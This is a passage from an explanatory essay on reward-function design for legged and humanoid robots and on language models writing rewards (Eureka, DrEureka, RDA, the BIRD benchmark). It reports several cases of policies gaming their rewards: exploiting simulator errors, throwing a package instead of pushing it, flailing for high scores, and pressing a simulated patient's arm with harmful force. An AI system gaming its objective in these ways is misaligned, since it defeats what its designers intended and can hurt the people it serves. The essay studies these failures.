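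Planning for the worst case makes the robot avoid anything new, including things the designer would have liked. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot could ask the designer instead. The method also has to solve a planning problem many times to infer what the designer meant, which is feasible in a small grid but takes a lot of computation for a humanoid. It covers only goals that can be written as weighted sums of the features it is given, so it can't recover any others.

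The experiment with food and water offers some support for the main assumption of inverse reward design, since 11 people wrote rewards that worked in the easy layouts but not in the hard ones. An agent that knew which layouts they had in mind would have had reason to be careful in others. But another five people wrote rewards that failed even in the easy layouts. Inverse reward design treats such mistakes as random, but many of these designers made the same mistake of ranking the states without adding up the rewards.

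## What can take the place of hand-written terms?

Every hand-written term has a weight that a designer can get wrong, so robotics researchers have looked for ways to write fewer terms. Some use a shorter list, some take the style of movement from recordings, and others replace penalties with physical limits. These methods all still need a designer, but they change what the designer has to decide.

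### Nine terms instead of twenty

Rewards for humanoid robots often have 20 or more terms. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, included a term only if they judged it necessary. They trained two humanoids, Unitree's G1 and Booster's T1, to follow speed commands on flat and rough ground. Training took 15 minutes on one graphics card, and the controllers then ran on the real robots. By the counting rule used earlier for walking robots, the reward has nine terms:

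- tracking the commanded linear velocity
- tracking the commanded turning rate
- lifting the swinging foot to a target height
- staying near a default pose
- keeping the feet parallel
- not crossing the feet
- staying up, which earns a fixed amount per step
- keeping the torso upright
- avoiding abrupt changes in action

The list has no terms for torque, joint acceleration, foot slip or collisions, but other parts of the set-up have some of the same effects. An episode ends when anything except a foot touches the ground, which discourages collisions more strongly than a small penalty would. Each joint's action range stops at its physical limit, so the policy can't command a position beyond it. The designers also used symmetry augmentation, which adds a mirror image of the robot's experience to the training data. What the robot learns about one leg then applies to the other, which discourages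 a limp.

Seo and colleagues also tied the size of the penalties to episode length, as Li and colleagues did for the humanoid with the cup. In simulation, Seo's team randomized friction, mass, motor gains and action delays, and pushed the robot every few seconds. They set one command in five to "stand still" so that the robot would not march in place.

None of the experiments isolates the effect of the shorter reward. Seo and colleagues varied the discount factor, the number of simulated robots and several details of the algorithm, but they trained every version on the same short list of terms. PPO, the usual algorithm for walking robots, learned much more slowly on that list, so the 15-minute figure is due in large part to their algorithms, which reuse old experience instead of discarding it. A direct test would be to train the same robot with the same algorithm on a 20-term reward.

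The short reward is useful mainly for practical reasons. It has fewer weights to tune, and each trial takes only minutes. Seo and colleagues show that nine terms can be enough for two humanoids, but they don't show that the extra terms in longer rewards slowed researchers down.

### Copying recorded motion

Some motions are hard to describe in formulas. To reward a cartwheel, a designer would have to specify when each hand and foot touches the ground and how the hips turn in between. Motion imitation replaces that description with a recording of a person doing a cartwheel and rewards the robot for matching it frame by frame.

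DeepMimic, a 2018 system for simulated characters, established this approach, according to Heyrman, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Domain Motion Embedding*. Its reward is a weighted sum of four tracking terms, and *Learning Diverse Humanoid Tasks via Synthetic Video Scenarios without Real World Data* (2026) still uses an adapted version:

r = w₁ × pose + w₂ × joint velocity + w₃ × hands and feet + w₄ × center of mass

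Each term is largest when the robot matches the recording exactly. The formula is the same for every motion, so a designer who wants a different style changes the recording. A term for foot air time becomes largely redundant because the recorded walk already sets how long each foot stays off the ground. AlphaStar's designers similarly relied on human games in place of hand-written terms.

*BeyondMimic* (Liao, Truong and colleagues, 2025) reduced the reward to seven terms. Four equally weighted terms compare the positions, orientations, linear velocities and angular velocities of selected body parts with those in the recording. Each applies the exponential formula from the walking robots' tracking terms to the mean squared error. The other three penalize joints near their limits, abrupt actions and body parts that hit each other. *PHUMA* (2025), a dataset of humanoid motions, lists σ, the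 width of the curve, as 0.3 m for position. With that value, the position term is exp(−0.1² / 0.3²) ≈ 0.89 if every tracked part is 10 cm from its target, and about 0.37 if every part is 30 cm away.

Small slips add up during a long dance, but a robot that drifts off course should still be rewarded for dancing well. Suppose it is dancing in perfect time but half a meter to one side of the recorded path. If the targets were fixed to the floor, every body part would be 0.5 m off and the position term would fall to 0.06. Liao and colleagues instead center the targets on the robot and turn them to face the same way, so the term stays at 1. Designers can add a separate reward for staying on the original path.

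In simulation, the method learned 25 recordings, each several minutes long, using the same settings for all motions, whereas earlier systems had often needed separate tuning for each one. The researchers then chose 29 difficult clips from these recordings to run on a real G1, including cartwheels, sprints and a jump with a full turn.

The short reward was not enough to learn the long recordings. Liao and colleagues divided each one into one-second pieces and started more episodes at the pieces where the robot often failed. They tested training with and without this rule, which they call adaptive sampling:

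| Motion | Iterations without adaptive sampling | Iterations with it |
|---|---|---|
| Soccer celebration (short) | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| Balancing on one leg (short) | 2,800 | 1,800 |
| First dance | Failed at a cartwheel | 8,000 |
| Second dance | Failed at a spinning jump | 9,000 |
| Fighting and sports | Failed at balancing | 10,000 |

The failed runs lasted 30,000 iterations. The reward was the same in both columns, so this curriculum made the difference. Termination rules also help define the task. An episode ends if the height or tilt of the robot's main body, or the height of a hand or foot, differs too much from the recording.

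Newer systems train a single network on thousands of motions. In *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?*, Amadio and Mingo Hoffman (2026) trained on 11,151 motions and tested on 1,024 others. In simulation, every version of their system completed all the test motions without falling. Removing the network's record of recent states raised errors in the position and orientation of the robot's base by 38% to 50%. But every version had the same reward, with penalties for foot force, foot slip, abrupt actions and joint limits, so the study doesn't show whether a motion tracker needs those penalties.

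Designers disagree on how many hand-written terms to keep. *ECHO* (2026), another motion tracker, has nine weights for tracking and eight more for staying up, foot air time, smooth movement and joint limits. Its largest weight is on an air-time term, even though the recordings it tracks also contain foot air time.

### What recordings require

Imitation also creates new work. A person and a robot have different proportions, so someone has to map each recorded pose onto the robot, a step called retargeting. Heyrman and colleagues note that this usually takes engineering for each pairing of actor and robot, and that simple methods produce motions the robot can't perform. They filtered out infeasible human motions by hand. From recordings of a dog, they discarded motions that bent the spine too far, because their robot's body is rigid.

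More recordings don't necessarily help. *Robust and Generalized Humanoid Motion Tracking* (2026) removed duplicates, infeasible motions and poor clips from two large collections, leaving about 3.5 hours. It argues that weak clips interfere with training. Choosing which clips count as good has much the same effect as a style term, although the choice never appears in the reward.

Where no suitable recording exists, designers can use hand-written terms at an earlier stage, to produce the reference motions. *FORGE* (2026) first trains a simplified model of a humanoid to generate these motions, then trains the full robot to follow them. The first-stage reward has terms for speed, step timing, gait shape and regularization. *FORGE* even specifies how the hands should swing at each speed. The arms hardly affect the simplified model, but the swing gives the full robot a more human motion to copy.

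A tracker also needs someone to decide which motion it should perform. Liao and colleagues trained a second network on the behavior of their trackers, so that it could generate new movements, and they steer it with cost functions while the robot runs. To send the robot to a point at distance d, they use

cost = (1 − e^(−2d)) × distance² + e^(−2d) × speed²

At 2 m, 98% of the weight is on getting closer, while at 10 cm, 82% is on slowing down. This is another hand-written weighted sum, but a designer can change it without retraining the robot.

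### Learning a style reward from 4.5 seconds of a dog

Frame-by-frame tracking is awkward when a robot also has to follow joystick commands, because the recording may show a walk at 1 m/s while the command is for 1.5 m/s. Adversarial motion priors (AMP) reward the robot for moving in the style of the recordings without tying it to a particular frame.

The method trains a second network, called a discriminator, alongside the policy. The discriminator receives two consecutive states and estimates whether they came from the recordings or from the robot. Training pushes its output D toward +1 for recordings and −1 for the robot. The robot then earns

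style reward = max(0, 1 − 0.25 × (D − 1)²)

The reward is 1 when the discriminator's output, D, is +1, 0.75 when D is 0, and 0 when D is −1. As the robot's movements become more realistic, the discriminator has to rely on subtler differences, so the reward function changes during training.

Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, used 4.5 seconds of recordings of a German shepherd pacing, trotting, cantering and turning. They mapped the motions onto Unitree's A1 and trained it on

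r = 0.35 × task + 0.65 × style

where the task part rewards only the commanded speed and turning rate. They compared this with a reward based on Rudin and colleagues', which has 13 hand-written style terms, and with a reward for the task alone. The table shows the cost of transport in simulation, which is the energy the robot uses per unit of weight and distance.

| Commanded speed | Learned style | 13 hand-written terms | Task only |
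|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m/s | 1.07 | 1.54 | 14.03 |
| 0.8 m/s | 0.93 | 1.37 | 8.00 |
| 1.2 m/s | 1.02 | 1.40 | 6.05 |
| 1.6 m/s | 1.12 | 1.41 | 5.18 |

The robot used 21% to 32% less energy with the learned style than with the hand-written terms. Its speed was about equally accurate with either, with an average error of 0.06 m/s. It walked slightly too slowly with the learned style and slightly too fast with the hand-written terms.

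The robot trained on the task alone tracked speed most accurately, with an average error of about 0.02 m/s, but it moved by vibrating its legs violently against the ground. This gait exploited errors in the simulator and would have been too dangerous to try on the real robot, so a designer who compared only speed tracking would have chosen the one controller that could not be used outside simulation.

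On the real A1, the policy with the learned style changed from a pace to a canter when the commanded speed rose from 1 to 2 m/s, although no reward term specified this change. Escontrela and colleagues attribute the low energy use partly to these gait changes and partly to the efficiency of the dog's own movements.

The comparison shows that a few seconds of data can replace 13 hand-written terms on this robot. It doesn't show that a robot trained with hand-written terms has to use more energy, because designers could have increased the penalty on effort. Escontrela and colleagues tested only one set of weights for those terms rather than the best that hand-tuning could achieve.

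With AMP, the designer still has to write a task reward and balance task against style. *Advanced Skills through Multiple Adversarial Motion Priors in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds that if several recordings suit the same task, the policy may settle on the easiest one or blend them. Heyrman and colleagues point out that AMP is also poorly suited to copying a particular performance exactly.

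### Setting limits instead of weights

Many regularization terms exist because motors and gears can break. A torque penalty protects them indirectly, since it penalizes all torque, including harmless amounts. The designer has to find a weight that keeps the robot below the dangerous level without making it sluggish. A constraint sets that level directly as a limit and doesn't penalize torque below it.

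In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) trained six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot with three reward terms and more than ten constraints. They changed only one reward coefficient between robots. They argue that constraint limits are easier to set than reward weights because limits have physical units, and that code can read some limits from the robot's description file.

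Their algorithm adds a logarithmic barrier to the objective for each constraint:

log(limit − cost)

Here the cost is an average over the robot's behavior. The barrier pushes harder as this average approaches the limit, ten times as hard with 1 unit to spare as with 10. An untrained robot may already be over the limit, where the logarithm is undefined, so the algorithm adjusts the limits to the current policy and guides the policy toward the real ones.

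Kim and colleagues say that designing a conventional reward often takes several months. Jemin Hwangbo, a co-author, reported in 2019 that ANYmal's walking reward took about two days. The time saved therefore depends heavily on the robot and on who does the tuning.

Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, found a simpler way to enforce limits. CaT stands for "constraints as terminations". When the robot exceeds a limit, the training code acts as if the episode might have ended, and reduces the present and future rewards accordingly. The probability of termination is

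δ = p × (size of the violation / largest recent violation)

where p is the highest probability the designer allows. If the robot breaks several limits at once, the largest δ counts.

Suppose the torque limit is 3 newton-metres, p is 0.25 and the largest recent violation is 2 newton-metres. A joint that uses 3.5 newton-metres gives δ = 0.25 × 0.5 / 2 ≈ 0.06, so the robot loses about 6% of its present and future reward. If the violation continues, the losses compound, and after 50 such steps, or one second, the next reward counts for only about 4% of its normal value. The method assumes that rewards are never negative, because otherwise the robot could make negative rewards count for less by breaking a limit.

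The gradual scale is essential because an untrained robot always breaks some limit. When Chane-Sane and colleagues made every violation end the episode, the robot learned nothing. They kept certain termination (p = 1) for a few dangerous events, such as hitting the ground with a knee. For the rest, they raised p from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. In simulation, the finished policy exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. Their version of an earlier constrained method exceeded it 8% of the time and earned less reward.

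CaT has more than 60 constraints, mostly because each joint and foot has its own, and some of them specify style rather than hardware limits. On flat ground, the body has to stay level, each foot has to stay in the air for 0.25 seconds and no more than two feet may touch the ground at once. Chane-Sane and colleagues switched these rules off on rough terrain, where a robot can't keep its body level while it climbs a platform as high as itself. With the rules left on, the real robot's success rate on stairs, a slope and a high platform fell from 79% to 34%.

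Turning the speed command into a constraint raised the success rate to 91%, mainly because the robot climbed stairs sideways more readily. But it also exceeded its torque limit 1.7% of the time, up from 0.5%.

### Which terms can designers drop?

A penalty on energy use is a good candidate for replacing several gait terms at once. In *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021) found that training robots to save mechanical energy produced different gaits at different speeds. The gaits resembled those of horses and sheep on flat ground and became irregular on rough ground, as animals' gaits do.

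*LoComposition* (Kordos, Franz and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct recent evidence about which terms are necessary. It trains Unitree's Go2 to cross rough ground using three reward terms: two for tracking speed and turning rate, and a penalty on mechanical power. The penalty is the sum of each joint's torque multiplied by its speed, and it grows over the first 12,000 training iterations. CaT enforces limits on torque, joint speed, joint acceleration, action changes and body tilt. The policy also receives a map of the ground around the robot.

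The researchers then removed, replaced or added one component at a time. They also trained the robot on Rudin and colleagues' conventional reward. Terrain level measures how difficult the ground became in training, and the last column gives the share of time steps in which the robot broke the limit it broke most often.

| Version | Cost of transport on flat ground | Terrain level | Limit violations |
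|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.28 | 3.1 | 0.5% |
| No power penalty | 1.18 | 3.7 | 0.9% |
| No limits | 1.53 | 2.5 | 53.4% |
| Penalties instead of limits | 0.34 | 3.0 | 1.9% |
| Extra limits on air time and foot contacts | 0.43 | 2.7 | 0.9% |
| No terrain map | Not measured | 1.4 | 1.4% |
| Conventional reward | 0.64 | 3.0 | 13.3% |

The full method has no terms for foot air time, clearance or contacts, but the robot learned to trot. It lifted its feet about 2.3 cm on flat ground and 5.7 cm on uneven ground. Adding rules for air time and foot contacts made the robot less efficient and worse on rough terrain. None of the three air-time thresholds tested restored the better gait.

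The limits and the power penalty mattered much more. Without limits, the robot exploited errors in the simulator. Without the power penalty, it crossed harder terrain in simulation but bounded, with all four feet off the ground about a quarter of the time. On a real Go2, that version failed all five attempts at a course with a 10 cm step, a 20 cm step and a ramp, while the full method succeeded in four of five. Bounding depends on precise timing. In simulation, a 20-millisecond control delay nearly tripled the bounding robot's speed error and raised the trotting robot's by about a third.

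The terrain map also helped replace the gait terms. A robot rewarded for saving energy lifts its feet as little as possible, which is risky near a step it can't see. Without the map, the robot held one leg far out in front to feel for obstacles. Designers of robots without such a map may still need a foot-clearance term.

Some of the advantages in the table partly reflect what the method was trained to do. Kordos and colleagues trained it to save power and respect the limits, then measured energy use and limit violations. The conventional reward had neither goal in the same form. They acknowledge this, and note that two other versions had the same power penalty but used more energy. They didn't run the conventional policy on the real robot. The comparison between limits and penalties is weaker than the rest because all the penalties shared one weight, and only one of the three weights they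 tried produced a stable trot. Separately tuned penalties might have done better.

Whether a constraint counts as a hardware limit or a style rule is partly a matter of opinion. Both CaT and *LoComposition* limit body tilt to 0.1 radians, or about 6°, but Chane-Sane and colleagues call this a style constraint, while Kordos and colleagues call it an operational limit. The two teams also use the same limits on joint acceleration and action changes, even though their robots differ. This suggests that designers sometimes carry limits over from earlier work, as they do with reward weights.

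In *MAPL* (2026), a model learns the reward for a legged robot from rankings of 2,000 pairs of trajectories. With rankings for speed alone, the robot's performance stayed near zero. Combining rankings for speed, stability and smoothness gave the best results, nearly twice as good as those from any two of the three. People still had to choose these criteria, though they wrote no formulas for them.

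Many designers still write long rewards. *CARO* (2026) trains a four-legged robot with 14 terms, including one for foot air time. *Shape Your Body* (2026), which trains controllers for robots of many shapes, has 23: two for tracking, two for staying alive and 19 penalties. It raises the penalties gradually and sets the main part of the reward to zero whenever that part would be negative. This keeps the robot from gaining by falling early. However, a robot that earns 2 points for tracking gets zero whether its penalties add up to 3 or 5, so it gains nothing by reducing them from 5 to 3.

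## Can language models write the reward instead?

A reward function is a short piece of code, so a large language model can write one. Since 2023, several teams have used language models to do the designer's trial and error, from writing the terms to revising the weights. In *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), the best-known of these systems, GPT-4 wrote rewards for simulated robots.

### How Eureka works

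A person supplies a simulator and a short task description, such as "to make the humanoid run as fast as possible". The search then goes through five steps:

1. GPT-4 receives the description and the part of the simulator's source code that computes the robot's observations. The code shows which variables a reward can use, such as joint angles or the position of the torso.
2. GPT-4 writes 16 candidate reward functions. Each has to return the value of every term separately, as well as the total.
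3. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on each candidate.
4. A fitness function, which is the benchmark's own measure of success, scores each policy. For the humanoid, it measures progress toward a distant target.
5. GPT-4 receives the best candidate, with a record of how each term and the fitness score changed during training, and writes 16 new versions.

Eureka runs this loop for five rounds and restarts the whole search five times, so it can try up to 400 rewards for one task.

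The record of individual terms helps GPT-4 decide what to change. If a term hardly moves during training, the prompt suggests rescaling it, rewriting it or dropping it. In one search, the humanoid's reward was

r = e^speed + e^height

where height is the height of the torso. The speed term rose from about 1 to 204 during training, while the height term stayed near 3.3. GPT-4 responded by dividing speed by 5 and height by 10 inside the exponentials, and it added a penalty for large actions. At the robot's speed of about 5.3 m/s, the new formula pays about 350 times less for a little extra speed but only about 30 times less for a little extra height, so posture gained influence relative to speed. The fitness score rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

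A revision can also raise the score while containing an obvious mistake. For a robot hand that turns an object, GPT-4 added a penalty for spinning the object faster than 5 radians per second:

penalty = e^(−10 × (spin − 5))

This formula is backward because it penalizes a spin of 5.1 by 0.37 and a spin of 6 by almost nothing. Even so, the hand's score rose from 9.29 to 10.43. The rise may be due to chance, since Eureka trains only one policy per candidate during the search. Nothing in the loop checks whether a term does what its name suggests.

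### Eureka against human-written rewards

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 tasks with ten kinds of robot. They report that its rewards outperformed those written by the benchmarks' designers on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalized improvement of 52%. The 83% seems to include ties, since Eureka matched or beat the human-written reward on all nine tasks in one benchmark and 15 of 20 in the other, or 24 of 29 in total.

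The human rewards had an advantage in the comparison because the benchmarks' designers had tuned the training settings to suit them. Eureka also had one, since it could score hundreds of candidates with the same fitness function that decided the final result. The experiment therefore shows that a large automated search can beat a finished human reward, but not that GPT-4 writes a better reward than an expert on the first try. Its first-round rewards were worse on average than the human ones.

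Eureka also improved human-written rewards, even poor ones, when it started from them. Ma and colleagues suggest that designers usually know which variables matter but are worse at combining them into a reward. This fits the study by Booth and colleagues, in which experts ranked states sensibly but misjudged how the rewards would add up.

The fitness function left out some things that people care about. In a separate test, a person watched the humanoid run and described in plain language what to change, and GPT-4 used this feedback to revise the reward. The resulting humanoid ran more slowly, at 5.58 against 7.53 for the fastest Eureka version, but 15 of 20 people who compared videos preferred its steadier gait.

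### DrEureka: onto a real robot

A reward that works in simulation can produce a controller that fails on a real robot. In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) extended the method to Unitree's four-legged Go1 and had GPT-4 choose the domain randomization as well as the reward.

They began by adding safety instructions to the task description. The prompt asked for a running speed of 2 m/s, a torso height near 0.34 m, a level body, smooth leg movements, small changes in action and joints that stay within their limits. GPT-4's final reward has one term for each of these, except that a single term covers both smooth movement and small changes in action. It multiplies the five terms instead of adding them:

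r = e^(−speed error) × e^(−5 × height error) × e^(−5 × tilt) × (joints within limits) × e^(−0.1 × action change)

The fourth factor is 1 if every joint is within its limits and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the terms makes standing still much less rewarding than adding them would. A robot that stands perfectly scores e^(−2) ≈ 0.14 for speed and 1 for everything else. If the five terms were added with equal weights, it would get 83% of the maximum reward, but the product gives it only 14%.

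The system tested the trained policy in simulation to find how far each physical property, such as friction, could change before the robot failed. GPT-4 then picked randomization ranges within those limits. The team trained policies on 16 sets of these ranges and ran them all on a 5-metre track.

| Reward | Domain randomization | Average speed on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Human-designed | Human-designed | 1.32 m/s |
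| DrEureka | Human-designed | 1.35 m/s |
| DrEureka | None | 1.21 m/s |
| DrEureka | GPT-4's, average of 16 | 1.66 m/s |
| Eureka, with no safety instructions | None | 0 m/s |

The best of the 16 policies reached 1.83 m/s. Most of the gain over the human design came from the randomization, since replacing only the reward raised the speed by 0.03 m/s. The human-designed controller had also learned to run at a range of speeds, while DrEureka's only had to run at 2 m/s. The safety instructions made a much larger difference. The policies in the third and fifth rows both had no randomization, but the one whose reward came from the safety prompt ran at 1.21 m/s and the other couldn't walk.

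Ma and colleagues also used the method for a task that had no existing reward, balancing the Go1 on a yoga ball. In the lab, with a loose strap to catch it, the robot stayed on for about 15 seconds on average, and outdoors one policy kept it on for more than four minutes. Here, too, the researchers put expert knowledge in the prompt, telling GPT-4 that any torque term should have a weight near 0.00001.

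### Racing without a fitness function

Eureka needs a formula that measures success, and some goals don't have one. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* started from the instruction to "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". In each of four rounds, GPT-4o wrote ten rewards and the system trained agents on five of them. GPT-4.1 then compared the agents in pairs, using video and driving data, and one of the researchers commented on the winner.

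The researchers repeated the whole process ten times and compared the results with Sophy, whose reward people had refined by hand. They counted an agent as valid only if it spent no more time in collisions or off the track than the worst of five Sophy agents.

| Version | Valid agents | Finished higher than Sophy on average |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward per round, with human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
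| Full system, with comments from a language model | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Human comments thus mattered more for clean driving than the number of candidates did. When GPT-4.1 judged which agent drove better, it agreed with people 74% of the time, almost as often as people agreed with each other (79%). Its agreement with people fell to 63% when it had only video.

The generated rewards had much the same terms as Sophy's. All 200 had terms for progress, collisions and leaving the track, and 91% had one for smooth driving. They differed mainly in their weights. After the researchers adjusted each reward's weights to imitate the best generated reward, its correlation with that reward averaged nearly 1. Good weights were still hard to find. When the researchers adjusted the weights and retrained an agent from a weaker search, it finished higher but collided more.

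The same system produced agents that raced in reverse or drifted around corners, each from a one-sentence request and a single search. People judged that both kinds followed the request, although nobody had an expert agent to compare them with.

### Showing the language model what happened

Eureka's statistics can't show that a robot reached its goal in the wrong way. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of those statistics with descriptions of video. Its system, RDA, uses GPT-5 to split an instruction into subtasks and writes a reward as a weighted sum with one component per subtask. After training, GPT-5 scores each subtask from video and explains what went wrong.

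In one task, a humanoid had to stand behind a package, keep contact with it and push it to a target. RDA's first policies leaned on the package with the torso. GPT-5 then multiplied the reward for moving the package by a contact measure that is zero unless both hands touch it. Eureka received the same instruction, but its robot threw the package to the target.

On four humanoid tasks, GPT-4.1 scored RDA's policies 0.70 out of 1 for following the instructions and Eureka's 0.47, although RDA's policies completed the tasks slightly less often. Lee and colleagues wrote the instructions for these tasks themselves because the benchmark has none. They found that reward terms could still conflict. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball discouraged the robot from learning to throw it.

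### BIRD: the methods on equal terms

By 2026 there were many such systems, but their teams had tested them with different tasks, language models and training budgets. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, from October 2026, introduced a benchmark called BIRD to compare them fairly. BIRD describes every method as a list of settings for the same loop, so two methods that share a setting also share the code for it. It represents 14 published methods, including Eureka, DrEureka, RDA and the Gran Turismo system.

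The researchers compared six of the 14 on 21 tasks from four suites:

- MuJoCo, with simple simulated bodies
- Meta-World, with a robot arm that moves objects
- Assistax, with a robot that cares for a patient
- HumanoidBench, with a humanoid that walks and crawls

Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. Five of the methods trained eight candidates in each of five rounds, and the sixth, CARD, trained far fewer. REvolve, which keeps several groups of rewards and combines the better ones, did best overall, and only RDA beat it on HumanoidBench. The differences among the other methods were mostly too small to rank them.

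The researchers then tested 30 individual design choices by adding them to Eureka, RDA and CARD on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- judging a reward by the training checkpoint that earned the most of that reward, instead of the last one
- giving the language model a summary of the feedback
- using task success as the fitness score
- showing the language model the last four turns of the conversation

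The statistics for each term, which are central to Eureka, are not on this list, although Ma and colleagues found that removing them lowered Eureka's average score by 28.6%. A newer language model may benefit less from them, or the benefit may depend on the task. With nine tasks, BIRD can miss moderate effects, so the other 26 choices may still help in some settings.

Simple choices were enough to produce the strongest method. The researchers started from RDA, tried 24 variations and kept a version with five additions. That version ranked rewards by a language model's judgment and came second across the 21 tasks. A variant that ranked them with the benchmark's own reward came first.

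Extra rounds of revision helped less and less. The researchers think this is probably because most of the generated rewards are weighted sums, and later revisions mainly change the coefficients instead of the structure. The Gran Turismo results are consistent with this, since those rewards differed mostly in their weights. Another likely reason is that several Meta-World tasks were already nearly solved. With a fixed budget of 16 candidates, results were about the same on seven of the ten Meta-World tasks whether Eureka wrote all 16 at once or revised them over several rounds.

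The revisions also did not bring the rewards closer to the ones people had written. Over five rounds on Meta-World, the average distance between each round's best reward and the benchmark's own reward rose slightly for all four methods tested. This distance ignores differences that come only from potential-based shaping. Rewards closer to the benchmark's were not noticeably better for training, so a language model can write a useful reward that differs from the expert's.

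### High scores for strange behavior

Two BIRD researchers also watched 257 clips of trained policies and rated whether each robot completed its task and whether it moved as they would expect. They didn't know which method had produced each clip, but they knew the purpose of the study.

Of the 67 learned policies rated on HumanoidBench, nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward, which comes with the benchmark. The raters judged all nine unnatural. The robots flailed instead of walking or crawling normally. A high score was therefore no sign of normal movement. This doesn't show that higher-scoring policies moved worse than the rest, because nearly every HumanoidBench clip got the lowest possible rating for naturalness.

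The researchers then wrote two policies by hand to check whether the learning algorithm was at fault. One hopped while facing backward and the other rocked in place, and both earned about as much reference reward as the learned policies. People had written the reference reward, so a language model that optimized it faithfully would reproduce its flaw.

In Assistax, a policy for scratching a simulated patient's itch scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of a 300 kg object, which would cause severe pain. The policy did poorly on the benchmark's separate measure of patients' preferences, which was not included in the reference reward.

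Watching videos is only a partial remedy. The raters' judgments of task completion correlated with the benchmark scores at 0.78 on Meta-World but only 0.36 on Assistax, where success depends partly on forces that a camera can't show. The two raters also agreed less about naturalness than about completion. On high-scoring policies, Claude Opus 5's completion ratings were nearly twice as far from the benchmark score as the human ratings. Methods like RDA may therefore get weaker guidance as their policies improve.

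### Is this still hand-coding?

In all these systems, language models write the formulas and choose the weights, but people still supply much of the design.

| Part of the design | Eureka | DrEureka | Gran Turismo | RDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task description | People | People, with safety instructions | People | People |
| Simulator | People | People | People | People |
| Terms and weights | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
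| Measure of success during the search | Benchmark's formula | Formula written by people | GPT-4.1's comparisons and a person's comments | GPT-5's judgments of video |

Having a language model write the reward is arguably still hand-coding, with the model as the author. The result is usually the same kind of multi-term sum, partly because people ask for it. The Gran Turismo researchers prompted for separate components with a weight for each, and RDA is designed to build its rewards that way. DrEureka's prompt nearly listed the reward terms in English. The Gran Turismo researchers also carefully named and commented the variables that GPT-4o could use, which gave it information about what the simulator's designers thought important. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) points out that Eureka's fitness function implicitly relies on pre-existing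 inputs. For two of Eureka's robot-hand tasks, the human-written bonus for reaching a target stayed in the training reward, added to whatever GPT-4 wrote.

The opposing argument is that describing a task is very different work from writing and tuning a reward. Someone who asks for a car that drifts doesn't need to know how to measure a drift, what weight to give it or how that weight interacts with a collision penalty. *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) takes this view, presenting Eureka as a milestone because it needs only source code and a task description to match or exceed expert designs. Eureka also did more than copy human rewards. Most of its rewards were only weakly correlated with the experts' rewards, and a few were negatively correlated but trained better policies. Needing a person to describe the goal doesn't make that person the reward's author, just as a client who describes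 a project to an engineer doesn't write the engineer's code.

The second argument is stronger for the formulas and weights, which took designers days or weeks in some of the earlier projects, but the first is stronger for deciding what counts as success. Eureka, DrEureka and most of the methods compared in BIRD define success with a formula written by people, and the hopping and rocking humanoids show how much such a formula can miss. RDA and the Gran Turismo system use a language model for part of the decision, but in Gran Turismo, removing the human comments cut the number of valid agents from ten to three.

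## What do these systems suggest about the rewards of more general agents?

The designers of OpenAI Five and ANYmal knew the task in advance, so they could list what counted as success, progress and damage. A general agent would have to take on tasks its designers never considered, from planning someone's diet to running experiments, and nobody could write and tune a separate list of weighted terms for each. Some researchers conclude that people should stop writing rewards by hand. Others expect that someone will still have to write a reward by hand, and that a mistake in it could be catastrophic.

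### Rewards based on measured consequences

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, predict in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that the next generation of agents will learn mainly from their own experience rather than human data. They object to rewards based on an expert's opinion of an untried action, because an agent trained on such opinions can't discover a strategy that the expert underrates. They want "grounded" rewards, which measure what happened after the agent acted. For example, a person who eats a cake and reports how it tasted supplies a grounded reward, but an expert who only reads and rates the recipe does not. Other grounded signals include exam results, profits, resting heart rate and the strength of a new material.

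A single signal of this kind would not let users direct the agent toward new goals. Silver and Sutton therefore suggest a neural network that observes the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs the reward. The network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps if the user asks to get fitter, or use exam results if the user asks for help with Spanish. The agent learns to maximize the current reward, while a slower process retrains the network to maximize the satisfaction the user reports.

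DeepMind's Capture the Flag agents had a similar structure, since they learned from weighted game events while an evolutionary process adjusted the weights. That process had an exact measure of success, the match result, whereas Silver and Sutton's version would rely on users' reports of their satisfaction.

In the simplest case, the network would only choose weights. For the fitness request, the reward might be

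r = w₁ × (fall in resting heart rate) + w₂ × (hours of sleep) + w₃ × (steps taken)

This is still a multi-term reward, but a network rather than a designer chooses the weights. The terms can conflict, because time spent walking can't be spent sleeping. *Experience Is More Than Reward* (2026) points out that Silver and Sutton don't explain which signal should take priority in such cases, or how the network would learn this.

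Silver and Sutton argue that people could often correct a bad reward by trial and error. If an agent made too many paperclips, the reward could change in response to signs of human concern, long before the agent used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to how people revise the goals they set for each other, and acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee perfect alignment. Both have since founded companies to pursue the general idea. *Era of Experience* (2026) reports that Silver left DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence, and Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* introduces Oak Lab, which Sutton cofounded to build agents that learn continually from experience.

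### Can better weights fix a bad measure?

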